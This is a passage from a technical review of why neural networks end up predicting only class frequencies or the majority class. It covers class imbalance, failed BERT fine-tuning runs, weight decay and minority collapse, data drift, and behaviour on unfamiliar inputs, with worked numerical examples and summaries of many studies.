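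The drop disappeared when Francazi and colleagues put equal numbers of examples from each class in every batch. This supports their explanation, since equal numbers balance the noise as well as the lengths. They also point out that *C* depends on the gradients, not directly on the number of examples. A class that is harder to learn can have larger gradients than an equally common class, and the imbalance ratio becomes a poor predictor of *C* as training goes on.

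### How long the minority class lags

Once the network has learned the majority, it still has to separate the rarer classes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports this order in a small convolutional network trained on 220 digit images, with 100 in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. The network first learned the two large classes, then to tell small classes from large ones, and only later to tell the two small classes apart, though class reweighting changes this order.

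Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain in *When majority rules, minority loses* why the second stage can be slow. They compare the solution that training would reach on all the data with the one it would reach on the majority alone, which they call the stereotypical predictor. They prove that the two solutions are very close when the minority contributes little to the loss. In one experiment, the minority made up about 3% of the images. The weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of their overall size, but moving from one to the other took an average of 469 epochs. The majority's gradient is zero at the stereotypical predictor, so only the minority's small gradient moves the weights.

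They also measured the delay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they kept only 50 of the 5,000 images in one class, an 18-layer network got almost none of those 50 right for about 60 epochs. It needed 292% more training to get 90% of them right than to reach 90% accuracy overall. The extra training fell to 164% when they kept 500 images, and to zero when they kept 4,000. At the most severe imbalance, the delay ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest.

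These figures measure accuracy on the training data, in problems where a large network can eventually fit nearly every example. They show how long a network may take to fit the minority class, but not whether it will recognise new minority examples.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects the delay. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) derive upper bounds on the time before training can begin to favour a minority at the majority's expense. Halving the minority's influence on the loss quadruples the bound for plain gradient descent, but only doubles it for simplified versions of two popular alternatives, AdamW and Muon. Upper bounds can't establish that one method is always faster, but the experiments showed a similar difference. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest words rose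 at first and then fell under AdamW and Muon, whereas it rose for the whole experiment under plain stochastic gradient descent.

Most of this evidence comes from images or large datasets. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the running example because it studies small networks trained on 30 tables of records, many with fewer than 2,000 rows. Accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs. In most of the tables, accuracy on the minority training examples fell to zero and then recovered, and the networks eventually fitted the training data almost perfectly. On test records, though, they were usually much worse at recognising the minority class than the majority.

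One table had about 100 majority records for each minority record but showed no early drop, because the two classes were almost completely separate. Another with a similar ratio also showed no drop, apparently because it had nearly 1,300 minority records. The drop was slight in tables with ratios of about 10 or less, which suggests that a 60:40 split should cause only a brief drop when the measurements are informative.

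Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks memorised the minority examples because they learned them late. The gap between training and test accuracy is good evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't establish that the order of learning caused it. A network that has only a few minority examples may memorise them even if it learns them early. Duplicating minority records before training raised accuracy on the minority somewhat, but a large gap remained in the most unbalanced tables, which suggests that scarcity was a problem in itself. Some test results also depend on very few records. The smallest table had seven minority examples, so a 20% test set would contain only one or two.

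### What makes the phase last

Predicting the class frequencies is normally a temporary phase. Most of the networks in these studies moved past it, including those trained on small tabular datasets and those trained on severely imbalanced classes. If a network still predicts only the class frequencies when training ends, either training stopped too early or something kept the network from learning to use the inputs.

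The gradient at the constant solution shows what the network needs in order to leave. Suppose every record gets a probability of 0.6 for A. The output biases then have a gradient of zero. Let *h* be the value of a hidden unit in the last hidden layer. Each A has an error of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and each B has an error of 0.6, so the gradient on the weight from this unit to A's logit is

0.6 × (−0.4) × (mean of h among A's) + 0.4 × 0.6 × (mean of h among B's)

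which equals −0.24 times the difference between the two means. If any hidden unit has a different average for A's and B's, this gradient isn't zero, and training starts to move the network away from the constant solution.

When the inputs are only weakly related to the label, the difference between the class averages is small, and in 200 records it may be mostly noise. The network then moves beyond predicting the class frequencies slowly, or does so by fitting noise in the sample. If the link between a measurement and the label reverses halfway through the records, the older and newer halves can cancel, leaving no average difference even though each half contains a clear pattern. The class frequencies don't cancel in this way, so the network can still learn them. A strong penalty on large weights can also offset the gradient before the weights have grown enough to affect the predictions.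 If each hidden unit outputs the same value for every record, the difference is exactly zero, and training the output layer further won't help, however informative the measurements are.

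## How stalled training and heavy regularisation flatten the outputs

A network can keep producing a constant output even when its inputs predict the labels well. The best-documented cases involve BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. BERT learned general patterns from a large body of text, and its users then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller labelled dataset. Some fine-tuning runs worked well, while others that differed only in their random seed did no better than guessing the most common label. The seed sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples.

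### Failed runs

*On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) examines failed training runs in the 24-layer version of BERT. It counts a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than you would get by always predicting the majority class. In one of the tasks, RTE, the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has 2,491 training examples, and the more common answer is right about 53% of the time. In ten failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed close to ln 2, or 0.693, throughout. A network that ignored the sentences and always gave the two answers probabilities of 53% and 47% would have a loss of 0.691, so the failed networks had learned almost nothing about the sentences. Overfitting can't explain these failures, because an overfitted network has a low training loss.

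In a failed run, the gradients were very small in the lower layers, nearest the input. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, and each layer rescales the gradient. If 20 layers each halve it, it shrinks by a factor of about a million, and the lowest layers hardly change. This is the vanishing gradient problem. In a successful run, the gradients were also small at first, but they began to grow after about 70 updates. By the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run.

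The failed networks had become worse at predicting missing words, BERT's original task, but this was a result of the failure. Other researchers had blamed the failures on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new task. When Mosbach and colleagues put the original weights back into about 10 of the 24 layers, starting from the top, the networks usually recovered the skill. The top layers still received large gradients and had changed a lot without learning the new task, while the lower layers had barely changed.

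### Too few examples or too few updates

The most popular explanation for failed runs was that the datasets were too small. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using 25 seeds per dataset. Training for the usual three epochs produced many more failed runs than three epochs on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as in the full-dataset runs, no runs failed on two of the datasets and only one failed on the third.

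With batches of 16, three epochs on 1,000 examples take about 190 updates, while three epochs on the full datasets take between about 690 and 19,600. Three epochs on the 200 records of the running example would take only 39.

The extra updates reused the same examples, so they added no information, and the networks still did worse on new examples than networks trained on the full datasets. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that dataset size in itself does not affect stability. In practice, though, small datasets tend to get fewer updates, because people usually fix the number of epochs. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 10% of updates, a practice called warm-up, so it rose more slowly in the longer runs. Either the extra updates or the slower warm-up could have prevented the failures.

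### Why the first steps matter

There is separate evidence that the early steps matter. BERT's standard recipe used a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so both are too small at first. The average of the squares catches up more slowly, which makes the early steps too large. Adam's inventors included a correction that multiplies the learning rate at step *t*, with the usual settings, by

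√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

The BERT recipe left out Adam's bias correction. If the gradient is steady, the uncorrected steps are 3.2 times as large as the corrected ones at the first update and 6.6 times as large at the twelfth. They are still 2.4 times as large at update 188, near the end of a three-epoch run on 1,000 examples. Learning-rate warm-up offsets part of this excess, but only until the warm-up ends.

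On RTE, restoring the correction made fine-tuning more stable for BERT and for ALBERT, a related network that reuses the same weights in every layer. It helped RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, somewhat less. Training for longer at a lower learning rate also improved stability. Mosbach and colleagues recommend combining the correction with warm-up, a low learning rate and 20 epochs. With these settings, mean accuracy on RTE over 25 seeds rose from 50.9%, which is below the majority baseline, to 67.3%. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement scored from −100 to 100, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 25.6 points to 1.8.

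The recipe drives the training loss almost to zero, which did no harm on these tasks. Doing so would be riskier with 200 records and weak measurements, where a network can reach zero loss only by memorising noise.

The remedy also depends on the learning rate. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, used the corrected Adam, warm-up and five epochs, but raised the learning rate to provoke failures. Between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. The internal features of the failed networks varied less across seeds than those of the successful ones. This fits the vanishing-gradient account, since all runs started from the same pretrained weights and the failed ones had moved less from them.

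### Whether newer models still fail

Failures of this kind still occur. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) followed the advice of Mosbach and colleagues and fine-tuned two networks on six language tasks with ten seeds each. For the large version of RoBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds averaged 11.1 points, and some runs ended up predicting the same label for every input. For Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger network, the standard deviation averaged 2.4 points.

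However, all ten Llama runs collapsed on three of the six tasks when Bui and Wang switched to focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already predicts confidently. In a test on one task, training only a small number of RoBERTa's weights, as LoRA and similar methods do, reduced the variation between seeds, but some runs still collapsed.

In a collapsed RoBERTa run, the feature vectors for ten different examples were nearly identical and the overall gradient was close to zero. Bui and Wang attribute this to the gradients of correctly and wrongly classified examples cancelling each other out. In a failed run, these gradients pointed in opposing directions in 90% of the updates.

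Gradient cancellation can show where a network is stuck without explaining how it got there. In the running example, if all 200 records have identical features and the network gives A a probability of 0.6, it classifies the 120 A's correctly and the 80 B's wrongly, and the gradients of the two groups cancel exactly. Any network at the optimal constant solution would show the same pattern when the features are identical.

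Bui and Wang's proposed remedy provides stronger evidence that cancellation matters. It multiplies the gradients of correctly classified examples by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so early on they cancel less of the gradient from misclassified examples. With this change, RoBERTa's average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 85.8%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell to 1.4 points.

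Two other studies report similar symptoms. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one RoBERTa run never correctly identified a positive example. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) trained networks to spot dishonest agents in a chess setting, and four of ten runs labelled every agent honest. Their validation accuracy was about 75%, the share of honest agents, at every checkpoint. The paper describes this as a local minimum that LoRA training could not escape. But one of the collapsed set-ups used meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, and its training loss fell from 0.90 to 0.001. That network fit its training tasks closely, so its collapse on validation data had a different cause from BERT's stalled runs.

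Some newer networks show no sign of the problem. *TabiBERT* (2025) introduces a Turkish language model with an updated BERT design, whose score on a task much like RTE varied by only 0.13 points across five seeds. But five runs could easily miss an occasional failure. If each run had a 10% chance of failing, all five would succeed 59% of the time.

### How features become identical

The position of one operation in the network may explain part of the difference between RoBERTa and Llama. Both are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to mix information between the words of a text. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention in an untrained language model works much like an average over the preceding words. Each layer of averaging makes the words' internal vectors more alike.

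Transformers also rescale these vectors to a standard size. Post-norm designs, including BERT and RoBERTa, do this after adding each layer's contribution. Once the vectors are nearly identical, training makes them longer before rescaling, and rescaling divides the gradient by the same factor as the vector. Unless gradient arriving by other paths compensates, the gradient shrinks geometrically on its way to the lower layers, which would have to change to make the vectors differ again.

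Wang and colleagues trained 48-layer models, and the collapsed runs stayed near the loss of predicting every word at its overall frequency, which is the optimal constant solution for a task with thousands of classes. Llama uses the pre-norm design, which rescales the input to each sublayer and is less sensitive to warm-up and learning rate. That may be why it was steadier, but it also differs from RoBERTa in size and training data. Wang and colleagues trained their language models from scratch, so their results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the cause of any particular fine-tuning failure.

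Nearly identical features can also be temporary. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small transformers on synthetic tasks. Their features became very similar while the loss stayed flat, and then the transformers abruptly learned the task. This happened with both Adam and plain gradient descent. A flat loss early in training can therefore mean the network needs more updates, as it did in the experiment with 1,000 examples.

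### When a penalty removes the signal

Heavy regularisation can flatten the outputs even when the optimiser works perfectly. The most common form is weight decay. Its simplest version adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

If the bell-curve measurement has class means 0.2 apart, increasing its weight *w* from zero at the constant solution lowers the average loss at an initial rate of 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. In a one-layer network, the penalty λw²/2 has a slope of zero at w = 0, so a very small weight adds almost no penalty. The best weight therefore shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. At λ = 0.05, it is about 0.16, compared with 0.2 without the penalty.

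With a hidden layer, the effective weight becomes a product *uv*, and the penalty is λ(u² + v²)/2. For a given product, the penalty is lowest when *u* and *v* are the same size. It then equals λ|uv|, which rises from zero with slope λ. If λ is above 0.048, any use of the measurement increases the penalty more than it reduces the prediction loss, so the best effective weight is exactly zero. An unpenalised output bias still learns the class frequencies, so the network gives every record a probability of 0.6 for A.

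With class means 2.0 apart, the limit is 0.48, so removing the stronger measurement takes a penalty ten times as strong as removing the weaker one. A penalty that is harmless on an easy problem can therefore erase the signal on a hard one. Even a penalty below the limit shrinks the weights considerably. At λ = 0.03, the effective weight of the weaker measurement falls from 0.2 to about 0.07.

### How small classes merge

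A similar trade-off between benefit and penalty leads to minority collapse, in which the small classes become indistinguishable from one another. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* predicted this collapse from a simplified network that keeps only the output layer. A real network computes each training example's features from the input, but in this model training sets them directly, on the grounds that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training examples. The model therefore does not account for how informative the inputs are.

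Suppose a class has *n* of the *N* training examples, and training raises each one's score for the correct class by a small amount *z*. The average loss falls by roughly (n/N)z. To do this, the network needs an output weight and *n* copies of a feature, all of which are penalised. The smallest possible total penalty is √n λz, where λ is now the geometric mean of the penalties on weights and features. The reduction in loss exceeds this penalty only if λ is below about √n/N, so as λ increases, small classes reach their limit first.

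*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) proves that this is the exact limit in a model with several large classes of equal size and several small ones. Hong and Ling tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, with five classes of 500 images and five of 100. The formula predicts that the small classes merge at √100/3,000, or 0.0033, and they merged at that value in an 18-layer network trained on the images.

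Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, express the limit as a class size. Their version doesn't allow negative features, because ReLU never produces them. In a problem with *K* classes, a class's features shrink to exactly zero when it has no more than

N² λ² K/(K − 1)

examples. With 3,000 images, ten classes and a penalty of 0.0033, this comes to about 110 images. A class of 100 loses its features, and a class of 500 keeps them. All the classes below the limit also end up with the same output weights.

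Both limits become stricter as *N* grows, but this does not imply that small datasets are safer. The limits depend on *N* because the models penalise every example's features separately. Ordinary weight decay penalises only the network's weights, however many examples there are.

Minority collapse can occur without the network predicting the majority class. Just past the limit in Hong and Ling's model, the network still distinguishes images of small classes from images of large ones, but it gives all the small classes the same score. In theory, a stronger penalty can lead to a stage where the small classes' scores depend only on the output biases, which favour the large classes, so images from small classes would get a large class's label. Hong and Ling saw no clear sign of this stage in their experiments.

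Labels with no training examples are an extreme case. *To See the Unseen* (2026) proves that once a network fits its data well enough, each training step with weight decay brings the output weights of these labels closer together. If two classes first appear after the training period, the network may be unable to tell them apart.

Complete collapse happens when the penalty is too strong even for the large classes. In Hong and Ling's model, this occurs once λ exceeds √n/N, where n is the size of the largest class. All the features and output weights are then zero, and only the biases remain. If the penalty on the biases is light, the output is close to the class frequencies, and the model always predicts the largest class, provided there is no tie. Dang and colleagues' model has no biases, so complete collapse gives every class the same probability.

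Real networks collapsed completely under weaker penalties than the theory predicts. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the predicted limit was 0.0075, but the network had collapsed by 0.0069. With three classes of 500 images and seven of 100, the predicted limit was 0.0102, but the network collapsed between 0.0086 and 0.0094. Hong and Ling also kept the penalties ten times weaker for the first sixth of training, to stop the features from vanishing at the start. A full-strength penalty from the first update could cause collapse sooner, because it acts before the network has learned anything that would offset it.

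### When no classifier can recover the classes

Features can become constant without any influence from the labels. In *Depth-Dependent Hidden-State Collapse in Dynamical System Autoencoders for LiDAR Point-Cloud Classification*, Medina and Lam (2026) used a laser scan of a forest with 798,452 points labelled as ground, trunk and branches, or canopy. They trained autoencoders, networks that learn features by reconstructing their inputs, and passed the features to separate classifiers. They trained a new autoencoder for each depth from one to five, where depth is the number of times the network applies the same learned step.

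The features from depths one to four supported accurate classification. At depth five, every feature was close to 0.9999 for every point, with a standard deviation of about 0.00001. With these features, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier both got a macro F1 score (an average over the classes that combines precision and recall) of 0.224688, the same as a baseline that always predicted the most common class. In repeat runs with five seeds, the random forest matched the baseline every time.

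Medina and Lam prove that when features vary very little, the distances between the class averages must be tiny. Tiny distances alone don't show that the information is gone, because multiplying the features by a million would restore them. The results from the two classifiers are more convincing because, apart from rounding, neither classifier is affected by the scale of the features. A random forest depends on the order of the values, and a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on relative distances.

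The autoencoders were trained on 638,761 points without labels, so neither a shortage of examples nor class imbalance can be the cause. Medina and Lam do not identify the cause. Feature values just below 1 would be consistent with units stuck at an upper limit, where gradients vanish. The design may also have contributed. The repeated step passes on a reconstruction of the input alongside the hidden features, but the loss measures only the reconstruction, so training doesn't force the network to store anything in the features. The shallower versions succeeded, which shows that the raw coordinates still separated the classes. To recover that information, a user would have to retrain the autoencoder or use the raw coordinates.

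## How changing data weakens the link between inputs and labels

When data change over time, even retraining on the same records may not recover the link between inputs and labels. A measurement can predict the label well in every period and still be unrelated to it in the pooled dataset.

Ordinary training ignores when each record was collected. It shuffles the records and minimises the average loss over all of them, and the finished network is then applied to later data. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) distinguishes two ways change can hurt this procedure. The training data may already mix two distributions, or the distribution may change after training ends. The analysis assumes unlimited training data to separate the effect of the change from that of a small sample.

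### When a measurement reverses its meaning

Suppose the only measurement is again the answer to a yes/no question, and its relation to the label changes halfway through the 200 records.

| Records | A's with "yes" | A's with "no" | B's with "yes" | B's with "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 42 | 18 | 8 | 32 |
| Last 100 | 18 | 42 | 32 | 8 |
| All 200 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

In the first half, predicting A for "yes" and B for "no" gets 74 of the 100 records right. In the second half, the opposite rule gets 74 right. In the full dataset, A makes up 60% of both the "yes" and the "no" records, so the answer doesn't help predict the class and a network can learn only the class frequencies. "Yes" and "no" are equally common in each half, so P(X) is constant and this is pure concept shift.

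Within either half, the lowest possible average loss is 0.547. For the pooled records it is 0.673, which the best constant prediction also achieves. At that prediction, the two halves' gradients for the weight on the answer cancel, so the weight stays at zero. Two million records in the same proportions would give the same result. Moving the threshold wouldn't help either, because the output is the same for every record.

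The cancellation is exact here partly because both halves have the same class frequencies. Suppose instead that the first half had 80 A's and 20 B's, the second had 40 A's and 60 B's, and each class had the same share of "yes" answers in each half as before. Overall, 65% of B's and 57% of A's would have a "yes". The answer would be weakly linked to the class, but A's would still be the majority among both the "yes" and the "no" examples, so the best rule would still predict A every time.

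### When the reversal is partial

A measurement can even determine the label within each period and still not improve on predicting the majority class when the periods are combined. Suppose 60% of the records in each period are A's. In the first 110 records, every B is marked "yes" and every A "no", and in the last 90 the marks are reversed. The 98 "yes" records then contain 44 B's from the first period and 54 A's from the second, and the 102 "no" records contain 66 A's from the first and 36 B's from the second. A's are the majority in both groups, so the most accurate prediction from this measurement alone is always A.

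Pooling limits how strongly a measurement can favor one class. If the measurement's relationship to the classes reverses exactly between two stretches, and the larger stretch contains a share *s* of the records, the pooled likelihood ratio can't exceed s/(1 − s). With 60:40 classes, the ratio must exceed 1.5 for B to be the better guess, so the best rule never predicts B unless one stretch contains more than 60% of the records. If the first stretch had 140 records and the second had 60, the best pooled rule would be 70% accurate.

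In the 110:90 case, the network always predicts A, but its scores still vary. The probability of B is 0.45 after a "yes" and 0.35 after a "no". This variation is useful only if the scores rank current records in the right order. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would label every "yes" record B, but in the most recent stretch every "yes" record is an A. If that relation continued, accuracy would drop from 60% to zero.

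Rankings can reverse almost this completely in real data. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) tests a topological measure of market data as a warning of crashes. The measure's AUC was 0.818 on data from 2007–2010 but 0.009 on the COVID episode, which means that nearly every crash window scored below nearly every calm one. The 0.818 comes from only 64 test windows, 10 of them positive, and neighbouring windows share 492 of their 500 days, so the effective sample is much smaller. The example also involves a single measurement instead of a neural network.

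### When old data are worse than none

If the relationship between inputs and labels changes after training (concept shift), a constant prediction can be better than a model that fit the old data well. Suppose the slope relating a measurement to the label was 1 in the old data and is 0.4 now. Using the old slope gives an average squared error proportional to (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, while ignoring the measurement gives 0.4², or 0.16. Ignoring it is better whenever the new slope is less than half the old one.

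Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, derive the equivalent rule for linear regression with a ridge penalty. With many equally variable features and the penalty tuned to the old data, more old data helps only if

κ cos θ > 1/2

where κ is the length of the new weight vector divided by the length of the old one, and θ is the angle between them. The amount of noise in the labels doesn't affect this limit.

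A model needs more data to learn the effects of low-variance features than high-variance ones, so on a small dataset it relies mainly on the high-variance features. A change in those features can therefore do harm even when data are scarce, while a change in low-variance features matters only once the model has enough data to use them.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of digits or clothing. At test time, they shuffled the lower-variance components between images, which removed those components' link to the labels. When few components were left unshuffled, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. All these tests changed the relation between inputs and labels after training, so they show the harm from outdated relations but not cancellation within a training set.

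### What a time feature can add

If the period a record comes from (first or second half) is also an input, the network can learn both rules from the first table and reach 74% accuracy. To do this, it needs a hidden layer or an extra input that combines the period with the answer. A single-layer network with only the two separate inputs adds their effects, so it can't learn that the answer means different things in different periods.

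The estimates also become noisier, because the network learns each rule from 100 records instead of 200. For a normally distributed measurement, the standard error of the difference between the class means rises from 0.144 to 0.204.

The larger problem is that the learned relation may not hold for future records. A network that has learned "after record 100, 'yes' means B" will apply that rule to record 201. It will be about 74% accurate if the latest relation continues, but 26% accurate if the first relation returns, which is far worse than always predicting A. With a feature that identifies a recurring condition, such as the season, the network can handle a return to a known relation, but neither that feature nor the record number lets it predict a relation that has never occurred.

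A random held-out set would not reveal the risk, because it would come from the same two periods and show about 74% either way. *Drift Happens* (2026) makes the general point that a model can perform well on data from the training distribution but fail on future data, so it scores models on later periods.

### When the old majority is no longer the majority

Under label shift, the measurements keep their meaning but the network's class frequencies become outdated. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of B are

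ln [p(x|B) / p(x|A)] + ln [P(B) / P(A)]

The network's log-odds for B are the sum of two terms, one from the measurement and one from the class frequencies. Training on 120 A's and 80 B's sets the second term to ln(80/120), or −0.405. If the next 200 records contain 80 A's and 120 B's, that term should be +0.405, so the network's log-odds for B are 0.81 too low for every record.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the evidence. The next table shows the results of applying the rule that was best for the old frequencies to measurements that follow a bell curve, after the shift has left only 40% of records as A's.

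| Difference in means | Share of records labelled A | Accuracy of old rule | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 41.0% | 60.1% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| 2.0 | 48% | 82.7% | 84.6% |

The rule labels almost every record A when the measurement is weakest, even though most records are now B's, but the outdated frequencies lower accuracy by only about two percentage points when the measurement is strongest. Anyone who knew the new frequencies could correct the predictions by replacing the second term.

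The majority label can be out of date before training ends. If 80 of the first 100 records in a 200-record dataset are labeled A, but only 40 of the last 100 are, A is still the majority label overall, with 120 records. A network that learned only these overall frequencies would always predict A and would be correct on about 40% of records like the latest ones.

Label shift changes some measures of performance but not others. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed classifier correctly identifies 75% of each of three classes. One class stays at half of the data, while the other two go from a quarter each to an eighth and three eighths. The classifier still identifies 75% of the first class, but only 80% of its predictions of that class are correct, down from 86%. Balanced accuracy depends only on the accuracy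 within each class, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. If accuracy within a class falls by more than sampling noise, either the inputs in that class have changed or the classifier has.

Label shift is seldom this easy to isolate in real data. In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025), a model of 2006 loan defaults greatly underestimated defaults in 2010 among borrowers with low credit scores. The paper treats this as concept shift, and adding rules learned from newer data brought the predictions close to the observed rates. But a general rise in defaults could produce a similar pattern. If the odds of default doubled for everyone, a 2% risk would rise to 3.9% and a 20% risk to 33%, so the gap would still be largest among the riskiest borrowers.

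### When inputs become unfamiliar

Covariate shift, a change in only the mix of inputs, doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the first yes/no example, from the discussion of weak evidence, A's made up 56% of the "yes" records and 65% of the "no" records. The accuracy of always predicting A would rise from 60% to 65% if all new records had a "no", and fall to 56% if all had a "yes".

New inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Kang and colleagues propose that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images or text, then tend to return to the optimal constant solution. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on changed inputs, including corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and reviews by other Amazon users. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish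 it from the training data. The score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separated them perfectly.

As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions. One of those losses trains a network to predict both an average and a spread, and the predicted spread increased on unfamiliar inputs, so the pattern can't be explained by all the outputs shrinking towards zero.

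Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the size of the network's features. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights, and after training these matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the training features lie. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that point partly in other directions, so the products are smaller. This shrinkage grows from layer to layer, and by the last layers the output depends mostly on the biases. The researchers calculated the output from the biases alone and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

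In the running example, suppose the biases contribute +0.405 to the log-odds of A, which alone would give A a probability of 0.6, and the measurements of a typical B contribute −2. The network then gives A a probability of 0.17 and labels the record B. If the measurements' contribution shrinks to a quarter of its original size, the probability of A rises to 0.48. If it shrinks to less than about a fifth, the label changes to A.

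According to a theoretical result for a simplified ReLU network with one output bias, the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary determine the bias the network learns. The bias therefore reflects the class frequencies only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. They made small changes to images of digits, calculated to mislead the network. The altered images produced larger features than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. Networks that predicted age from faces returned to the constant solution when the researchers blurred the images, but not when they added speckled noise. More noise led to higher predicted ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

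The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could bring the average prediction closer to the class frequencies even without any shift.

The optimal constant solution doesn't always favour one class. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a network that reverts to predicting the class frequencies becomes less certain instead of repeating a single label. The experiments support the idea that networks can move toward a constant output, but they don't test how often this leads to majority-class predictions on small, unbalanced datasets.

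### When unfamiliar inputs produce confident errors

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this finding with earlier work by Hein and colleagues, who showed that ReLU networks can be extremely confident far from their training data. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. If the logits of two classes have different slopes on such a piece, the gap between them keeps growing as the input moves outwards, and the probability of one class approaches 1.

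A drift in one direction can make a network predict the same label for every record, and that label can be the minority class. For the bell-curve measurement with a difference of 0.2, the correct log-odds of B are 0.2x − 0.425, which is negative for almost all the training records. If a new instrument reported values near 50, a network that had learned this formula would give every record a probability above 0.999 for B. The probability of A would be above 0.999 for values near −50.

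Unfamiliar inputs may have affected the income classifiers that Mattioli and colleagues trained in one US state and tested in others. The collapsed networks did not all predict the same class, although they would have if each had returned to the majority class of its training data. However, the networks also had different settings, so unfamiliar inputs are only one possible explanation.

Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding is correct under different conditions. They expect predictions to diverge in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation, and to return to a constant in networks with many inputs, normalisation layers or softmax outputs. Normalisation can keep the features within bounds, but softmax doesn't prevent confident errors, because it only limits a probability to 1, which is complete confidence.

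In their own experiments, they trained small regression networks on x² between −3 and 3. Of 15 networks with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, 14 diverged in both directions, and the other returned to its output bias on one side. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The optimal constant solution was 3, the average of x² over the training range. So a network can give nearly the same output for all distant inputs even when that output isn't the optimal constant solution.

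TabPFN and similar networks learn from millions of synthetic tables, then classify new records by comparing them with a labelled training set. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealised version of these networks makes the same prediction for all extremely unfamiliar records. The network normally gives more weight to training records that resemble the new one. If the new record is so unfamiliar that these weights become equal, the network averages over the whole training set, whatever the record contains.

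The proof covers only one layer of attention in an extreme limit, while the real networks have many layers. It also doesn't show that the shared prediction equals the class frequencies. The researchers present the limit as the end point of a trend, not as a description of any experiment.

They also tested a version of TabPFN pretrained on synthetic data that changed over time. It did not solve the problem on their 14 datasets and performed worse on three of them. The datasets mostly test changes in the inputs or their setting, so these results provide little evidence about relations that reverse over time.

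The running example has 200 records and a handful of measurements, and the evidence that predictions would return to the class frequencies in this case is indirect. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, whereas a network with few inputs and no normalisation is closer to the conditions in which Rocha and colleagues expect divergence.

### Evidence from small, drifting datasets

The closest documented case is in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Multimodal Framework with Genomic Reconstruction for DLBCL Drug Response Prediction*, which tests models that predict how patients with a type of lymphoma respond to drugs. In one experiment, models were trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones. Two existing models, DeepTTC and BANDRP, each had an accuracy of 65.85%, a precision of 67.50% and a recall of 96.43%. These percentages match a test set of 41 patients with the following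 results for each model.

| True class | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27 | 1 |
| Negative | 13 | 0 |

Each model labelled 40 of the 41 patients positive and wrongly labelled the other negative. Labelling everyone positive would have been slightly more accurate, at 68%. The models' AUCs were 0.62 and 0.60, but with so few patients, neither is clearly different from 0.5.

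Weak evidence alone can't explain this result, because the paper's own model reached an AUC of 0.90 on the same patients. Drift may have contributed, but the time split doesn't separate its effect from other causes. A simple neural network on the same split labelled only 28 patients positive and ranked patients no better than chance. To attribute the result to drift, the researchers would have to show that DeepTTC and BANDRP predict both labels when trained on the same number of patients from a stable period.

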